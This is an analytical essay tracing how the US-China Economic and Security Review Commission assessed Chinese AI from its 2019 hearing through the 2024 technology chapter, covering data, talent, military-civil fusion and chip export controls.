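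The commissioners pressed Kania harder on China's ambition than on its ability. Michael McDevitt and Kenneth Lewis both wanted to know who in China had stated the goal of *surpassing* the United States. McDevitt had been looking for such a statement by Xi Jinping, and asked whether Kania was relying on think tanks or on officials. She cited a 2014 Politburo study session at which Xi had spoken of a historic opportunity to leap ahead, remarks by Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the military's science and technology commission, and an authoritative PLA textbook with a new section on "intelligentization". She acknowledged that the textbook identified the United States only implicitly, as the leader that a latecomer should overtake. Lewis asked her to send the sources to the staff in writing. The exchange was useful because it is easy to exaggerate a country's ambition by quoting an essay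 from a military newspaper as if it were policy.

Lee asked how to recognize the moment when the United States should become more worried. Kania said she would watch talent. Ding suggested watching for jumps in test results, as had happened in image recognition, and for new industries such as fully self-driving taxis. Toner doubted there would be such a moment, because she saw AI as the next wave of software, and software had changed warfare through years of steady investment rather than in one leap. She thought the Pentagon's most important AI problem was how it bought software and stored data.

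Kania also warned that military gains from AI are hard for either side to assess because AI mostly improves existing weapons. She had found both militaries inclined to assume the worst. Ding made a similar point when McDevitt brought up Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. The launch shocked Washington into spending more on science and creating the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA. But Ding said Americans had also overestimated Soviet technology, and their reaction may have raised the risk of war through miscalculation.

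### Does a larger population mean better AI?

One popular argument that China would eventually win in AI was based on its population. AI systems learn from data, and China has more phone users producing it than any other country. Its companies should therefore be able to train better systems, attract more users with them, and collect still more data. If this were right, the United States could do little about it, because it can't match China's population.

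Kania thought China's data advantage "can be exaggerated" because the value of data depends on the application. Payment records from hundreds of millions of shoppers will help a company predict purchases, but they won't help guide a missile. She did see a risk in medicine, as Edward You of the FBI had in 2017. The Chinese genetics company BGI was amassing biological data, and some Chinese health companies had partnerships with American hospitals and universities.

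Ding's testimony gives several examples that fit this view. Chinese companies did well in Chinese-language speech and text because they were close to the people who spoke it, although Microsoft had made progress there too. They did well in facial recognition partly because the Ministry of Public Security shared data with them. That advantage depends on the government's willingness to watch people and share the results, so a large democracy would not automatically have it. Ding thought American companies were ahead in ordinary business software, partly because they kept their data in more standardized form. The United States also had records from years of flying drones in the field, which a country could not get from smartphone users, however many it had.

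Ding also raised a more technical objection, that developers can manufacture some of their data. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, collected data on real roads but had also run millions of miles in simulation. Commissioner Michael Wessel had mentioned that self-driving cars could recognize a pedestrian or a cyclist but not a branch falling in front of them. Such events are rare, so a company has to drive a very long way to record enough of them, but with a good simulator it can generate as many as it needs. Ding said that if simulation became more important, computing power could partly make up for a smaller population. How well this works depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real world.

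Ding also questioned whether a data set belongs to a country, since American researchers had worked with Chinese hospitals and published papers based on Chinese patients' records. Wessel replied that government controls restricted how those researchers could use the data, whereas China had simply taken American data. Ding agreed. Wessel worried more about theft, both of patients' records, as in the breach of the health insurer Anthem, and of the data that self-driving car companies were collecting. All three witnesses thought cybersecurity mattered, and their reasons didn't depend on the population argument.

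A narrower claim holds up, which is that China has an advantage in data where the data is about its own residents, where the state collects and shares the records, or where having a large number of cases helps. The Commission returned to data in 2026, when it focused more on factories than on phones.

### Open research and Chinese students

Talent had also told the panel that American science is strong because it is open, and that Beijing knows it can use that openness to obtain technology without paying for the research. He asked how to protect both the openness and the technology.

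Toner answered by contrasting AI with rocket fuel. A researcher who learns a secret formula for fuel can take it home and use it immediately. Most AI research has no such formula to steal, because even companies publish their advances freely. The two most widely used toolkits for building AI, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook, and every outsider who adopted them strengthened those companies and the United States. Toner also said that researchers who used the tools could not turn them to their own benefit. That is an overstatement, because a Chinese startup that builds a product with PyTorch benefits, as does Facebook. The weaker claim that such openness isn't a one-way loss is enough to support her argument.

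Kamphausen identified another weakness: Google and Facebook are not national champions, as some Chinese companies are, so their gains are not automatically available to the US government. Kania had already observed that some American institutions were unwilling to work with the military.

Lewis then asked how many Chinese students and researchers were working on AI in the United States. Nobody knew, although much of the policy debate concerned these people. Toner recalled a figure of around 20 percent for workers in Silicon Valley and offered to follow up, but Lewis replied, "Twenty percent doesn't tell me anything." Kania could add only an estimate from the researcher Alex Joske that China had sent several thousand military scientists abroad, some of them in AI.

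Toner argued that a very small minority of applicants had ties that should disqualify them, and that long delays for everyone else were a "self-inflicted wound" because people who worked in America were not working in China. She wanted better screening, faster processing and an easier path from student visa to permanent residence. Kania also wanted to keep talent, but she called for more attention to the organizations that recruited scientists for the Chinese state, including centers in Silicon Valley and Boston.

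Toner and Kania disagreed openly only once. Lewis asked whether China's use of AI against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang should affect American cooperation. Toner said the role of AI there had been "a little overstated" and that the Communist Party would like outsiders to think its technology was very sophisticated. She said the abuses were happening because the Party was willing to commit them, and that it was using plenty of crude methods. Kania said she disagreed, but Cleveland was short of time and moved on before Kania could explain. In October the Commerce Department restricted American sales to SenseTime, Megvii and several other Chinese technology companies over their part in the repression in Xinjiang. Ding had listed SenseTime and Megvii among China's leaders in facial recognition.

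### Is every Chinese AI company a military supplier?

Cleveland's opening statement implied that, since outsiders cannot see most military contracts, it is prudent to treat every Chinese AI company as a supplier to the PLA, and every American partner of such a company as an indirect supplier. Many people in Washington were beginning to draw this sweeping conclusion. They reasoned roughly that AI has both civilian and military uses, and that private companies do much of the most advanced work, as the Commission observed in 2017. Beijing has written military-civil fusion into its five-year plan, Made in China 2025 and the AI plan, and Xi chairs the body that coordinates it. In their view, a company in a one-party state would find it hard to refuse a request from the army.

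Kania gave the commissioners evidence for much of this. Baidu, "seemingly" Alibaba, and Tsinghua University were actively supporting the PLA in some cases. Government guidance funds mixed public money with venture capital. The PLA had begun running DARPA-style prize competitions and had small teams in Shenzhen, China's center for electronics manufacturing, looking for commercial technology it could use.

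Kania also gave the best reply to the sweeping argument. When Commissioner Andreas Borgeas spoke of the "seamless synergy" between commercial, military and civilian work in China, she said that the system was "not seamless yet" and that seamlessness was the aspiration. She saw Xi's need to head a commission in person to push the policy through as a sign of how much inertia stood in the way. Xi's role was one of the main pieces of evidence for the sweeping argument, but on her reading it counts against it, or at least against the idea that the policy was already working. Kania also noted that Beijing had modeled parts of military-civil fusion on the United States, with its long history of close ties between defense, industry and universities.

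The weak step in the sweeping argument is inferring that a company supplies the PLA because it could be made to. Showing that a given company does so requires evidence such as a contract, a joint laboratory or a purchase notice. Kania had such evidence for some institutions and hedged even there. Secrecy is a good reason for caution over a particular deal, but it is not evidence that a transfer took place.

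The reply has limits. Practice can catch up with policy, so a partnership that is harmless when an American university signs it may not be five years later. Friction elsewhere in the system is also little comfort if the army can get what it wants from a handful of the best companies.

The choice matters for policy because an official who accepts the sweeping version can screen by nationality alone, while one who thinks practice lags has to find out what each company and laboratory does, which takes Chinese speakers, time and money. Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI on the back of commercial technology* (2019) placed the hearing within a wider argument over dual-use tools, both within and between countries.

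### What the Commission kept

The Commission released its annual report, the first to discuss AI at length, on 14 November 2019. The report covered AI alongside new materials and new energy, and organized the whole discussion around military-civil fusion. TechNode (2019), a news site covering Chinese technology, summarized the AI part the next day.

The Commission's judgment was more specific than in 2017, when it had declared China "on par" with the United States. It now found that China generated enormous amounts of data and was quick to put AI to use, but that its chip industry was largely inferior and it lacked talent compared with the United States. This assessment kept two of Ding's distinctions, between applications and the layers underneath them, and between having many people in AI and having enough good ones. The finding on chips filled the largest gap in his comparison.

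Ding's main conclusion came through less clearly. According to the sentence TechNode quoted, Chinese companies and institutes were advancing uses of AI that "could undermine US economic leadership" and give China an asymmetrical advantage in warfare. The testimony doesn't contradict this, because the sentence claims only that these things could happen. But a reader who saw only that sentence would not guess that Ding, one of the three AI witnesses, had spent most of his time arguing that China was not poised to overtake anyone, or that another witness had said China had yet to achieve significant success.

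TechNode gave a blunter account of China's data advantage, attributing it to the volume of data that the country's large internet population produces. The witnesses had told the Commission that volume matters for some applications and hardly at all for others.

The Commission largely followed Kania on military questions. It attributed the hope of surpassing American forces through AI to Chinese military strategists, and her sources support little more than that. It found that the breadth and secrecy of military-civil fusion made it more likely that American academic and business partnerships would help China's military. It did not find that every Chinese AI company worked for the PLA. This claim about risk is more careful than Cleveland's opening statement and much easier to defend. But the finding omits Kania's point about inertia, so a reader can easily mistake the breadth of the policy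 for its success.

### What the Commission asked Congress to do

The witnesses had mostly asked for things the United States could do for itself. Ding wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment to give legislators better measurements before they acted. He also wanted help for inventions stuck in the "valley of death" between laboratory and market, including a Defense Department loan program for risky startups. In place of talk about supremacy, he wanted more work on preventing AI accidents. Toner and Kania both called for more basic research. Kania also called for science education, stronger data security rules and closer partnerships between government and industry.

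Some of this reached the Commission's recommendations. The Commission proposed extending the research tax credit to the early stages of deploying new products, provided that companies made them mainly in the United States. This aim is close to Ding's, though a tax credit helps a profitable manufacturer more than a startup with no profits to tax. The Commission also asked for a National Science Foundation study of Chinese influence in the bodies that write technical standards, and for an early-warning system for supplies of critical materials.

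The recommendations closest to military-civil fusion dealt with universities. The Commission wanted the FBI to bring back an advisory board on higher education, where officials and university representatives would meet twice a year to review how well campuses protected sensitive research. Kania's written testimony had cited a letter in which the American Council on Education, which lobbies for universities, urged the same thing. In 2017 the Commission had asked the FBI only to warn universities, whereas a standing board would also give them a way to respond.

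The Commission also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to assess Beijing's efforts to co-opt researchers and students at American universities. The office was to count the Chinese students and researchers in science and engineering and record their affiliations, their fields and where they later worked. Lewis had wanted such data in June. The recommendation also covered visa screening, but the Commission's requests did not include Toner's proposals to make it easier for those who passed screening to stay.

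## 2020 to 2023: chips, cloud computing and trained people

None of the Commission's four annual reports from 2020 to 2023 had a chapter devoted to AI. Commissioners and staff wrote mostly about the chips, data centers, data and trained people a country needs to build AI. Their views on Chinese AI itself are scattered across sections on other subjects. In the *2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021), for example, AI comes up in a section on synthetic biology, new kinds of vehicles, cloud computing and digital currency.

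In 2019, members of the Commission pressed Elsa Kania on whether Beijing meant to surpass American military power or just match it. The Commission concluded in its December 2020 report that Beijing meant to surpass it, as it recalled in *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023). This judgment was about China's intentions for its armed forces as a whole. It did not address whether China had the means to surpass the United States in AI, and the Commission examined those means one at a time over the next three years.

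### 2021: the cloud as a market

Many companies get the computing power for AI through cloud computing, which means renting computers in someone else's data center. The Commission's April 2021 hearing on China's economic plans had a panel on cloud computing, vehicles and synthetic biology. In the section that followed, *The Chinese Communist Party's Economic and Technological Ambitions* (2021), the Commission found that Chinese competitors might challenge America's global dominance of cloud computing in developing markets. It named AI as one of several technologies that Beijing wanted to support by protecting its cloud industry. The Commission also repeated its 2017 complaint about unequal market access.

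The commission also looked at how American restrictions were changing Chinese policy. Since 2018 the Commerce Department had put nearly 250 Chinese companies and research institutes on its Entity List, which requires sellers to get a license before supplying them with goods covered by US export rules. Ling Chen of Johns Hopkins University testified that Beijing treated the success or failure of sanctioned Chinese technology companies as "a matter of national survival". Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called Beijing's approach "offensive decoupling", meaning that China was moving production of key goods home while making the rest of the world depend more on Chinese products.

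Loren Brandt, an economist at the University of Toronto, gave the commissioners a reason to doubt that top-down plans would work. He attributed the decline in China's productivity growth since 2007 to increased state direction of the economy. The Commission added that workers' education and skills had not kept up with what new high-tech industries needed, a point it returned to in 2023.

### 2022: a list of weak points

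The Commission held seven hearings in 2022 and took testimony from 74 witnesses, according to its *2022 Report to Congress*. None had AI in its title. A June hearing on supply chains came closest to the subject. Mark Dallas of the Council on Foreign Relations told commissioners there that Chinese industrial plans increasingly emphasized basic technologies such as AI, semiconductors and data, because officials thought these would let China leapfrog to the technological frontier.

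*U.S. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities and Resilience* (2022) draws on a series of 2018 articles in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper about 35 "chokepoint" technologies that China got from abroad. CSET, the Georgetown research center, had analyzed the articles. Several concern chipmaking: the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon, the software engineers use to design the circuits, and photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in the printing. The list is more convincing from a Chinese ministry's newspaper than it would be from an American critic. But the articles were four years old by then, and the newspaper had some reason to emphasize weaknesses because it was calling for a national effort.

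The Commission thought Beijing had become more anxious about these dependencies because of American penalties on the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE and the coordinated sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. The sanctions showed Beijing what several countries could do together by cutting off technology. According to the Commission, Beijing responded by speeding up its plans for self-reliance. This is the main difficulty with export controls, since a restriction that holds China back in the short term also gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers they would otherwise have ignored.

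In 2022 the Commission complained that the United States was controlling too little technology. Congress had told the Commerce Department in 2018 to identify "emerging" and "foundational" technologies that needed controls, but in May 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave up trying to keep two separate lists. The Commission called this an "ongoing failure." It warned that without an adequate list, the government committee that reviews foreign investments might never hear of some deals, because it uses such lists to decide which ones investors must report. Jeremy Pelter, the Bureau's acting head, had defended its approach to the Commission in 2021, saying the Bureau did not want to get so far ahead of allies in regulating new technologies that they would not follow.

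In *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), the Commission described industrial-scale theft of foreign intellectual property and a Chinese rule that makes civilian researchers report software flaws to the government before telling the public. In 2023 it warned that Chinese state hackers had already targeted private American firms' advances in AI models.

### The October 2022 export controls

The 2022 report was current to 7 October, the day the Bureau announced new controls on chips. In *A Seismic Shift*, CSIS called them the most expansive export control action in decades. The Commission therefore could not judge in 2022 how the most important American measure on Chinese AI was working, and the report that went to Congress in November still included the Commission's criticism of the Bureau for doing too little.

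The controls introduced five license requirements. In the Commission's later summary, a license was now necessary:

- to sell China the top-end chips that developers use to train machine learning models and build supercomputers;
- to sell it certain advanced chipmaking equipment;
- to send it advanced chips and supercomputers made in other countries with American technology, with extra restrictions on 28 firms that had helped the Chinese military with high-performance computing;
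- to supply any item under US export rules to a Chinese factory making advanced chips, if the seller knows that is where it is going;
- for Americans, including residents and companies, to help develop or produce advanced chips in China.

The Bureau also set thresholds for what counted as an advanced chip factory. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold was the 16 or 14 nanometer (nm) generation or below. Smaller numbers mean newer generations, which pack more circuitry into the same space. The threshold was 18 nm or below for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and 128 layers or more for NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off.

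The third requirement relies on the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US government regulate a sale between two foreign companies if the goods were made with American technology or software. The government had used the rule against Huawei in 2020. Huawei designed its own chips but paid TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. Because TSMC used American design software, the government could use the rule to stop it from making Huawei's chips, and Huawei's phone business suffered badly.

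The ban on finished chips affects which models a Chinese company can train now, while the limits on equipment and expertise affect whether China can replace those chips later. If the chip ban alone had worked, Chinese factories would eventually have made replacements.

### Why aim at compute?

Most other ways for American officials to restrict Chinese AI were unpromising. Helen Toner had told the Commission in 2019 that AI companies publish their advances, so there was little secret knowledge to guard. Withholding data would have done little because China gathers its own. Restricting the entry of researchers would have meant turning away people whom American laboratories wanted.

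Chips are physical goods, and few companies could make the best ones. According to the Commission, Nvidia and AMD supplied 95 percent of the Chinese market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train almost all AI models. The Chinese military depended on the same suppliers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 97 AI chips in the military's public purchase records from 2020, and American firms had designed nearly all of them.

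The Commerce Department said it restricted sales because advanced computing would help the Chinese military plan operations, improve autonomous weapons and simulate nuclear weapons, and would help the state monitor its citizens. The department restricted sales to the whole country instead of relying on naming particular buyers because the same chip can serve all these purposes and many harmless ones.

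Restricting sales to named buyers had not worked well. CSET identified 273 companies that supplied the PLA with AI equipment, and as of 2021 only 22 of them were on American export control or sanctions lists. In 2019 the commissioners had argued over whether to treat every Chinese AI company as a possible military supplier. The October rules in effect did so for the most powerful chips, because the seller needs a license whoever the customer is. This requirement also burdens a Chinese hospital that wants the same hardware as a weapons laboratory, and the American company that would have sold it.

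The new rules were also more ambitious than earlier policy, because they were meant to keep Chinese chipmaking at its existing level. Washington had informally tried to keep it two generations behind the American industry, which allowed China to advance as long as the United States did too.

### Smuggled chips, rented chips and a 7 nm surprise

The Commission heard evidence on the controls on 13 April 2023, at a hearing on China's pursuit of defense technologies, and assessed them that November in its section on weapons and export controls. It thought that losing access to the best chips threatened to slow Chinese AI, and that existing export controls and investment restrictions were "insufficient" to stop American and foreign technology from reaching China's defense sector. The second judgment covered far more than AI chips. The two judgments are compatible, but the Commission had better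 evidence that technology was getting past the restrictions than that Chinese AI was slowing.

Smuggling was the most visible way around the rules. Vendors in a Shenzhen electronics market were offering Nvidia's A100, a chip barred from China, for about $17,700, which was $7,000 over the suggested price. The chips were still getting in, but buyers were paying roughly two-thirds more for them, a real cost to anyone who needed thousands. The Commission predicted that smuggling was probably not viable for long because Washington and its partners would refine the rules. It offered little support for this prediction, and its own enforcement figures are evidence against it. The Bureau issued 41,446 licenses in fiscal year 2021 and made 1,030 checks on how goods were used, about one check for every forty licenses.

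Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not buy. The speech recognition firm iFlytek had been on the Entity List since 2019, but the *Australian Financial Review* reported in March 2023 that it was training models on rented servers that contained Nvidia chips. In 2021 the Commission had worried about Chinese cloud companies selling abroad. Now cloud computing offered Chinese customers a loophole, because a rule about who may receive a chip does not obviously cover who may use one remotely.

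Chinese manufacturing was the hardest problem to assess. News broke in 2022 that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had produced a 7 nm processor, well past the limit in the rules. Many analysts doubted that SMIC could make such chips in quantity with a good yield (the share of chips on each wafer without defects). Then Huawei put a 7 nm SMIC processor in a mass-market phone. Douglas Fuller, a specialist on the Chinese chip industry at Copenhagen Business School, had thought the yield extremely low, but changed his assessment in September 2023 after hearing from people in the industry that Chinese plants could still get the equipment.

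According to the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, the equipment controls had a basic flaw. Much of the equipment for making 7 nm chips can plausibly also make 28 nm chips, an older generation that the rules allow. A Chinese factory could say it was buying a machine for an old production line, and the Bureau had few inspectors to check. The Commission gave another possible explanation for SMIC's progress, that outsiders had underestimated the company before October 2022 and were now surprised by advances it had already made.

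SMIC's success in making the phone's processor doesn't show that it could make chips for training large AI models in useful numbers. Those chips are much larger, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect.

The Commission's text is inconsistent about how far China lags in chipmaking. In its discussion of AI, the Commission wrote that experts considered Chinese-made chips "a full three generations" behind the leading foreign ones. Ten pages later, it wrote that Chinese factories were probably still getting the equipment to make chips only one or two generations behind. The first statement may have been written before the news about the phone, but both were in the text Congress received.

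The Commission was more positive about allies. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make chipmaking machines that China could not easily replace, had agreed to related controls, but unlike the United States they had not forbidden their citizens to help Chinese chipmakers. The Commission thought the controls could work only if allies cooperated in this way, and even then only for a limited time. It quoted Cordell Hull, a former acting head of the Bureau, who called export controls a "time-limited solution". No one could measure until later how much the controls had reduced China's compute.

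### Military AI after the April hearing

In the same section, the Commission gave about ten pages to the PLA's use of AI, its longest treatment of AI in these four years. The witnesses in April had included Kania, testifying on this subject for the third time, and Gregory Allen of CSIS. The Commission judged that the United States was ahead in several military uses of AI, such as aircraft, and that China was becoming more competitive in computer vision and underwater drones.

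Evidence about individual companies had mostly been missing in 2019. After that year's hearing, CSET reviewed PLA contracts and found that most of the PLA's AI equipment suppliers were nonstate technology companies founded after 2010. One of the larger AI firms, 4Paradigm, had contracts to build software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions. Goldman Sachs invested in 4Paradigm in 2020, months after the company won PLA contracts. Another supplier, StarSee, made mapping tools that could identify foreign weapons and had tracked American naval assets as far away as the coast of California.

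The Commission's assessment of PLA spending on AI went beyond its evidence. CSET's count of public contracts suggested that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, and an earlier CSET study estimated that it spent no more than $2.7 billion in 2018. The Commission said it was "reasonable to consider" that spending had since passed $2.7 billion, because the technology had advanced. That may be right, but the Commission gave no new data to support it.

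Chinese research on underwater drones, for example, was far ahead of their practical use. By 2019, more than 40 Chinese universities had a total of 159 projects on them. But the largest vehicles could run for only 24 hours on a battery, gliders had to surface to send data, and the AI could not yet identify targets reliably. The Commission still thought the vehicles might make it harder for American submarines to operate undetected near Taiwan.

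Allen agreed with the 2019 witnesses that the value of China's data depends on what it is used for. SenseTime had improved its software with face scans from Xinjiang, but Allen said such data had "limited relevance for military applications". China has also fought few foreign wars in which it could have gathered more relevant data.

### Large language models, one year after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, the Commission gave one main paragraph of its military AI discussion to large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It suggested that LLMs would interest the PLA because they might analyze data quickly, write advanced algorithms and compose disinformation. The only model it named was OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023.

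The Commission treated large language models as an American technology that China might acquire. It saw a risk of technology transfer because Chinese firms were recruiting AI scientists abroad and because Microsoft, a leading investor in OpenAI, had its largest research base outside the United States in China. It gave no example of knowledge about language models reaching China in these ways, and it named no Chinese language model, so the passage did not show legislators how far behind Chinese developers were. The Commission's only other mention of language models concerned censorship. It said that Party committees and regulators were monitoring commercial models in case people used them to challenge the Party's control.

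ChatGPT did more than any other product to change how Washington thought about AI, but the Commission's thinking in 2023 did not yet reflect that change. It still saw AI as a way to improve weapons and surveillance, and chips as the thing to control. The only sign of the later AI race was a warning in the section's abstract that a "decisive lead" in AI could help alter the global balance of power.

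### How many people, and how good?

On 24 February 2023, two months before the defense hearing, the Commission held a hearing on education and training, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Educating and Training the Next Generation Workforce* (2023). Robin Cleveland, who had co-chaired the 2019 AI hearing, also co-chaired this one. The Commission then covered the subject at length in *China Educating and Training Its Next Generation Workforce* (2023), a section on Chinese education from village schools to doctorates.

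By simple counts China was well ahead.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New undergraduates, 2021 | 4.3 million | 2.1 million |
| Bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, 2020 | over 1.7 million | 437,000 |
| New doctorates in science and engineering, forecast for 2025 | over 77,000 | about half as many |
| Universities in the world's top 100, 2023 | 7 | 34 |

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Peterson (2023), a CSET analyst, described the central plans behind China's AI workforce. The education ministry set up a standard AI major in 2019, and 440 universities had adopted it by the time of the testimony. Peterson also counted at least 36 AI colleges and 18 AI research institutes. Elite universities adopted the major first, and its later spread to weaker ones raised doubts about what the students were learning.

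Denis Simon, who had helped run Duke University's campus in China, asked about this rapid growth, "who is teaching these kids?" Only 38 percent of Chinese university professors had a doctorate in 2018. Simon thought the best 25 or 30 civilian universities were good, but he called the drop in quality below them "very, very sharp".

Tests of students support Simon. Prashant Loyalka of Stanford and colleagues found that Chinese and American students began science and engineering degrees with nearly equal critical thinking skills. The Americans then improved, while the Chinese students got worse, perhaps because they were almost certain to graduate whether or not they worked. In another study, of final-year computer science students, the average American did better than the average student at an elite Chinese university.

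These are averages, but frontier AI research does not depend on the average graduate. The Commission described AI and semiconductors as fields in which a small number of highly trained people can make major strides. If China's best few universities train enough of them, the weakness of the other 400 AI programs hardly matters for building a frontier model, though it still matters a great deal for getting AI into hospitals, offices and factories.

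Jeffrey Ding, by then a professor at George Washington University, focused his testimony on that second problem. He sorted the indicators in an international innovation index into those that measure invention and those that measure how inventions spread through an economy. China's average world rank was about 14 on the first group and 47 on the second, a difference Ding called a "diffusion deficit".

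The gap depends partly on which measures are counted. Two of China's worst ranks in the second group are for research money from abroad and for joint ventures and alliances, and neither directly measures whether Chinese factories use new technology. Without them, the second group's average would be about 39, still far behind 14. The Commission accepted Ding's point and found that Chinese education was relatively strong at supporting breakthroughs but struggled to spread knowledge to industry and train workers. By 2026 its working group was describing Chinese factories as the place where AI improved fastest in use, which is hard to reconcile with a large diffusion deficit.

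Others thought it sensible to concentrate money at the top. The Commission quoted Kai-Fu Lee, the venture capitalist whose views it had also used in 2017, who argued that the method could be "both highly inefficient and extraordinarily effective". Anna Puglisi of CSET testified that China was getting better at directing resources toward key technical problems and that Americans should not underestimate it. An Australian think tank had found that China led in high-impact research in 37 of 44 technologies, including AI algorithms and hardware. The Commission warned that this finding was based on publications, which Chinese universities reward, and might overstate China's progress.

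The Commission also took shortages of AI engineers as a sign that training was inadequate. For every ten open positions in each field, China had about four AI chip engineers, two machine learning engineers and one computer vision engineer. However, shortages also appear when demand grows faster than any university could respond, and the worst shortage was in computer vision, where the Commission thought Chinese AI was strongest. The evidence of inadequate training is clearer for semiconductors. The industry expected to be short of 200,000 to 300,000 trained people, yet only about 14 percent of graduates from the leading microelectronics colleges went into it, in large part, according to Simon, because many lacked the skills companies wanted.

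### Who stays and who goes back

In 2019 no witness could tell the Commission how many Chinese researchers were working on AI in the United States. In 2023 the Commission had more figures, but few were specifically about AI.

The best data on where elite Chinese AI engineers lived came from the think tank MacroPolo, which looked at 2,800 of them in 2019. About three-quarters lived outside China, and 85 percent of those were in the United States. More than 90 percent of the Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in 2017. On these numbers, China was losing many of the best people it trained to its main competitor.

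There were signs that the United States was attracting and keeping fewer Chinese students and scientists. By one estimate, more than 1,400 Chinese scientists left American universities for Chinese ones in 2021. The number of Chinese students at American universities fell from about 373,000 in 2019 to 290,000 in 2021, partly because of the pandemic. In a Chinese company's surveys, the share of respondents who wanted to study in the United States fell from about half in 2015 to 30 percent in 2022. Academics who returned to China cited its funding and facilities, American suspicion of Chinese researchers, and violence against Asian Americans. The stay rates cover people who graduated before relations worsened in 2018, and the Commission acknowledged that the rates might have started to fall since then.

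Beijing was trying to speed this up. It paid for some students to go abroad on condition that they return and work in China for several years, and offered others laboratory posts or startup money. It also used overseas networks to appeal to those who had settled abroad permanently. The Commission cited a paper its staff had published on these programs in October 2020, and judged that the programs still attracted mainly second-tier researchers. One study found that young Chinese academics who turned down the offers were more productive than those who accepted.

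### What the Commission asked for

From 2021 onward, the Commission's recommendations relevant to AI are mostly about trade, investment and export licenses. None of the recommendations below mentions AI by name.

**2021**

- A government report on Chinese cloud companies: what they do in the United States, what support they get from Beijing, and whether American companies can compete freely in China.
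- Regulations to limit the access of Chinese-owned companies developing self-driving vehicles, with particular attention to the data they collect.
- A power to screen, and if necessary stop, American investment that moves critical production to China.

**2022**

- A new federal office to map critical supply chains, including semiconductors.
- Help for small companies with federal research grants to keep out Chinese investors interested in technologies of military value.
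- Yearly public disclosure by American corporations of their holdings in firms linked to China's military.

**2023**

- Hearings on merging the two export licensing systems, one for weapons and one for goods with both civilian and military uses.
- Authority for the committee on foreign investment to review deals that could help a foreign country become technologically self-sufficient.
- A Government Accountability Office study, within 180 days and then every year, of whether the new chip controls were stopping China from buying or learning to make advanced semiconductors.
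- A second study by the same office of whether American researchers get as much access to science in China as Chinese researchers get in the United States.

The request for a study of the chip controls was probably the most useful, because the Commission had many examples of evasion but no estimate of how many chips China had gained or lost. In 2025 the Commission returned to the idea of a single licensing system with a larger proposal to merge whole offices.

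The workforce section produced only one recommendation, the study of scientific access. The *South China Morning Post* reported that witnesses in February had urged the United States to attract top talent from China and to teach AI in schools. Ding thought the United States should be able to keep its lead even if it changed nothing, and told the commissioners that "sometimes the status quo is a defensible policy option". As in 2019, the Commission had good evidence that the United States gained from Chinese researchers who stayed, but it did not ask Congress to make it easier for them to stay.

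## 2024: what the hearing and the technology chapter said about Chinese AI

In 2023 the Commission gave large language models one main paragraph. A year later it wrote about 26 pages on Chinese AI in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter that also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The Commission sent the annual report to Congress on 19 November, according to the letter in USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The Commission judged that China was having "mixed success" in AI. It thought the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and models, and that each country had some advantages in data.

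### The hearing on 1 February

Commissioners Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel chaired the hearing behind the chapter. In USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), Helberg opened by saying that China has four times as many people as the United States, so at equal productivity it could have four times the GDP and maybe four times the military. "So parity means the West is losing," he said. But his argument concerns output per person across a whole economy, and a country could match America's best AI models and still be far less productive. The Commission had already found Chinese AI "on par" in 2017, which would count as losing by Helberg's standard.

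Nine witnesses spoke on three panels, none of which was about semiconductors. The first panel covered Chinese technology products in the United States. Its witnesses were Nazak Nikakhtar of the law firm Wiley Rein, Ivan Tsarynny of the security company Feroot, and Jack Corrigan of CSET. Most of the testimony that the Commission later used on AI came from the other two panels.

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security spoke about the military. The Commission cites him in support of its judgment that AI will be a core part of Chinese military strategy because the PLA wants to exploit weaknesses in the technology American forces use and make decisions faster than they do.

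Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation testified that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) could make Chinese online influence operations cheaper, larger, more convincing and harder to detect.

Ngor Luong of CSET testified about investment, the institutions behind commercial AI in China, and the Biden administration's 2023 order restricting American investment there. In her testimony, which CSET posted as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, she said that Chinese spending on research and development had grown by 10 percent in 2022, above the target of 7 percent a year. But she and two colleagues had found that most of the government guidance funds that steer money toward industries such as AI "fail to live up to their ambitions".

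The remaining three witnesses spoke mainly about other technologies. Edward Parker, also of RAND, covered quantum technology. Michelle Rozo, vice chair of a national commission on biotechnology, thought China was better organized than the United States to combine AI with biology because Beijing had treated this as a national priority for years. Jeffrey Nadaner of the company Govini testified on batteries.

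Staff used this testimony mostly for the military and investment passages. They compared chips, models, data and talent using newspapers, think tanks and company announcements, and cited no hearing testimony for those comparisons. They had sourced their AI material in much the same way in 2017.

### Chips and the software around them

The Commission relied on an August 2024 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that Chinese firms were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Chinese state investment in semiconductors since 2014 had passed $150 billion, by the Economist Intelligence Unit's count, and in May 2024 Beijing announced a further $47.5 billion fund. Yet China made only about 1 percent of its lithography machines.

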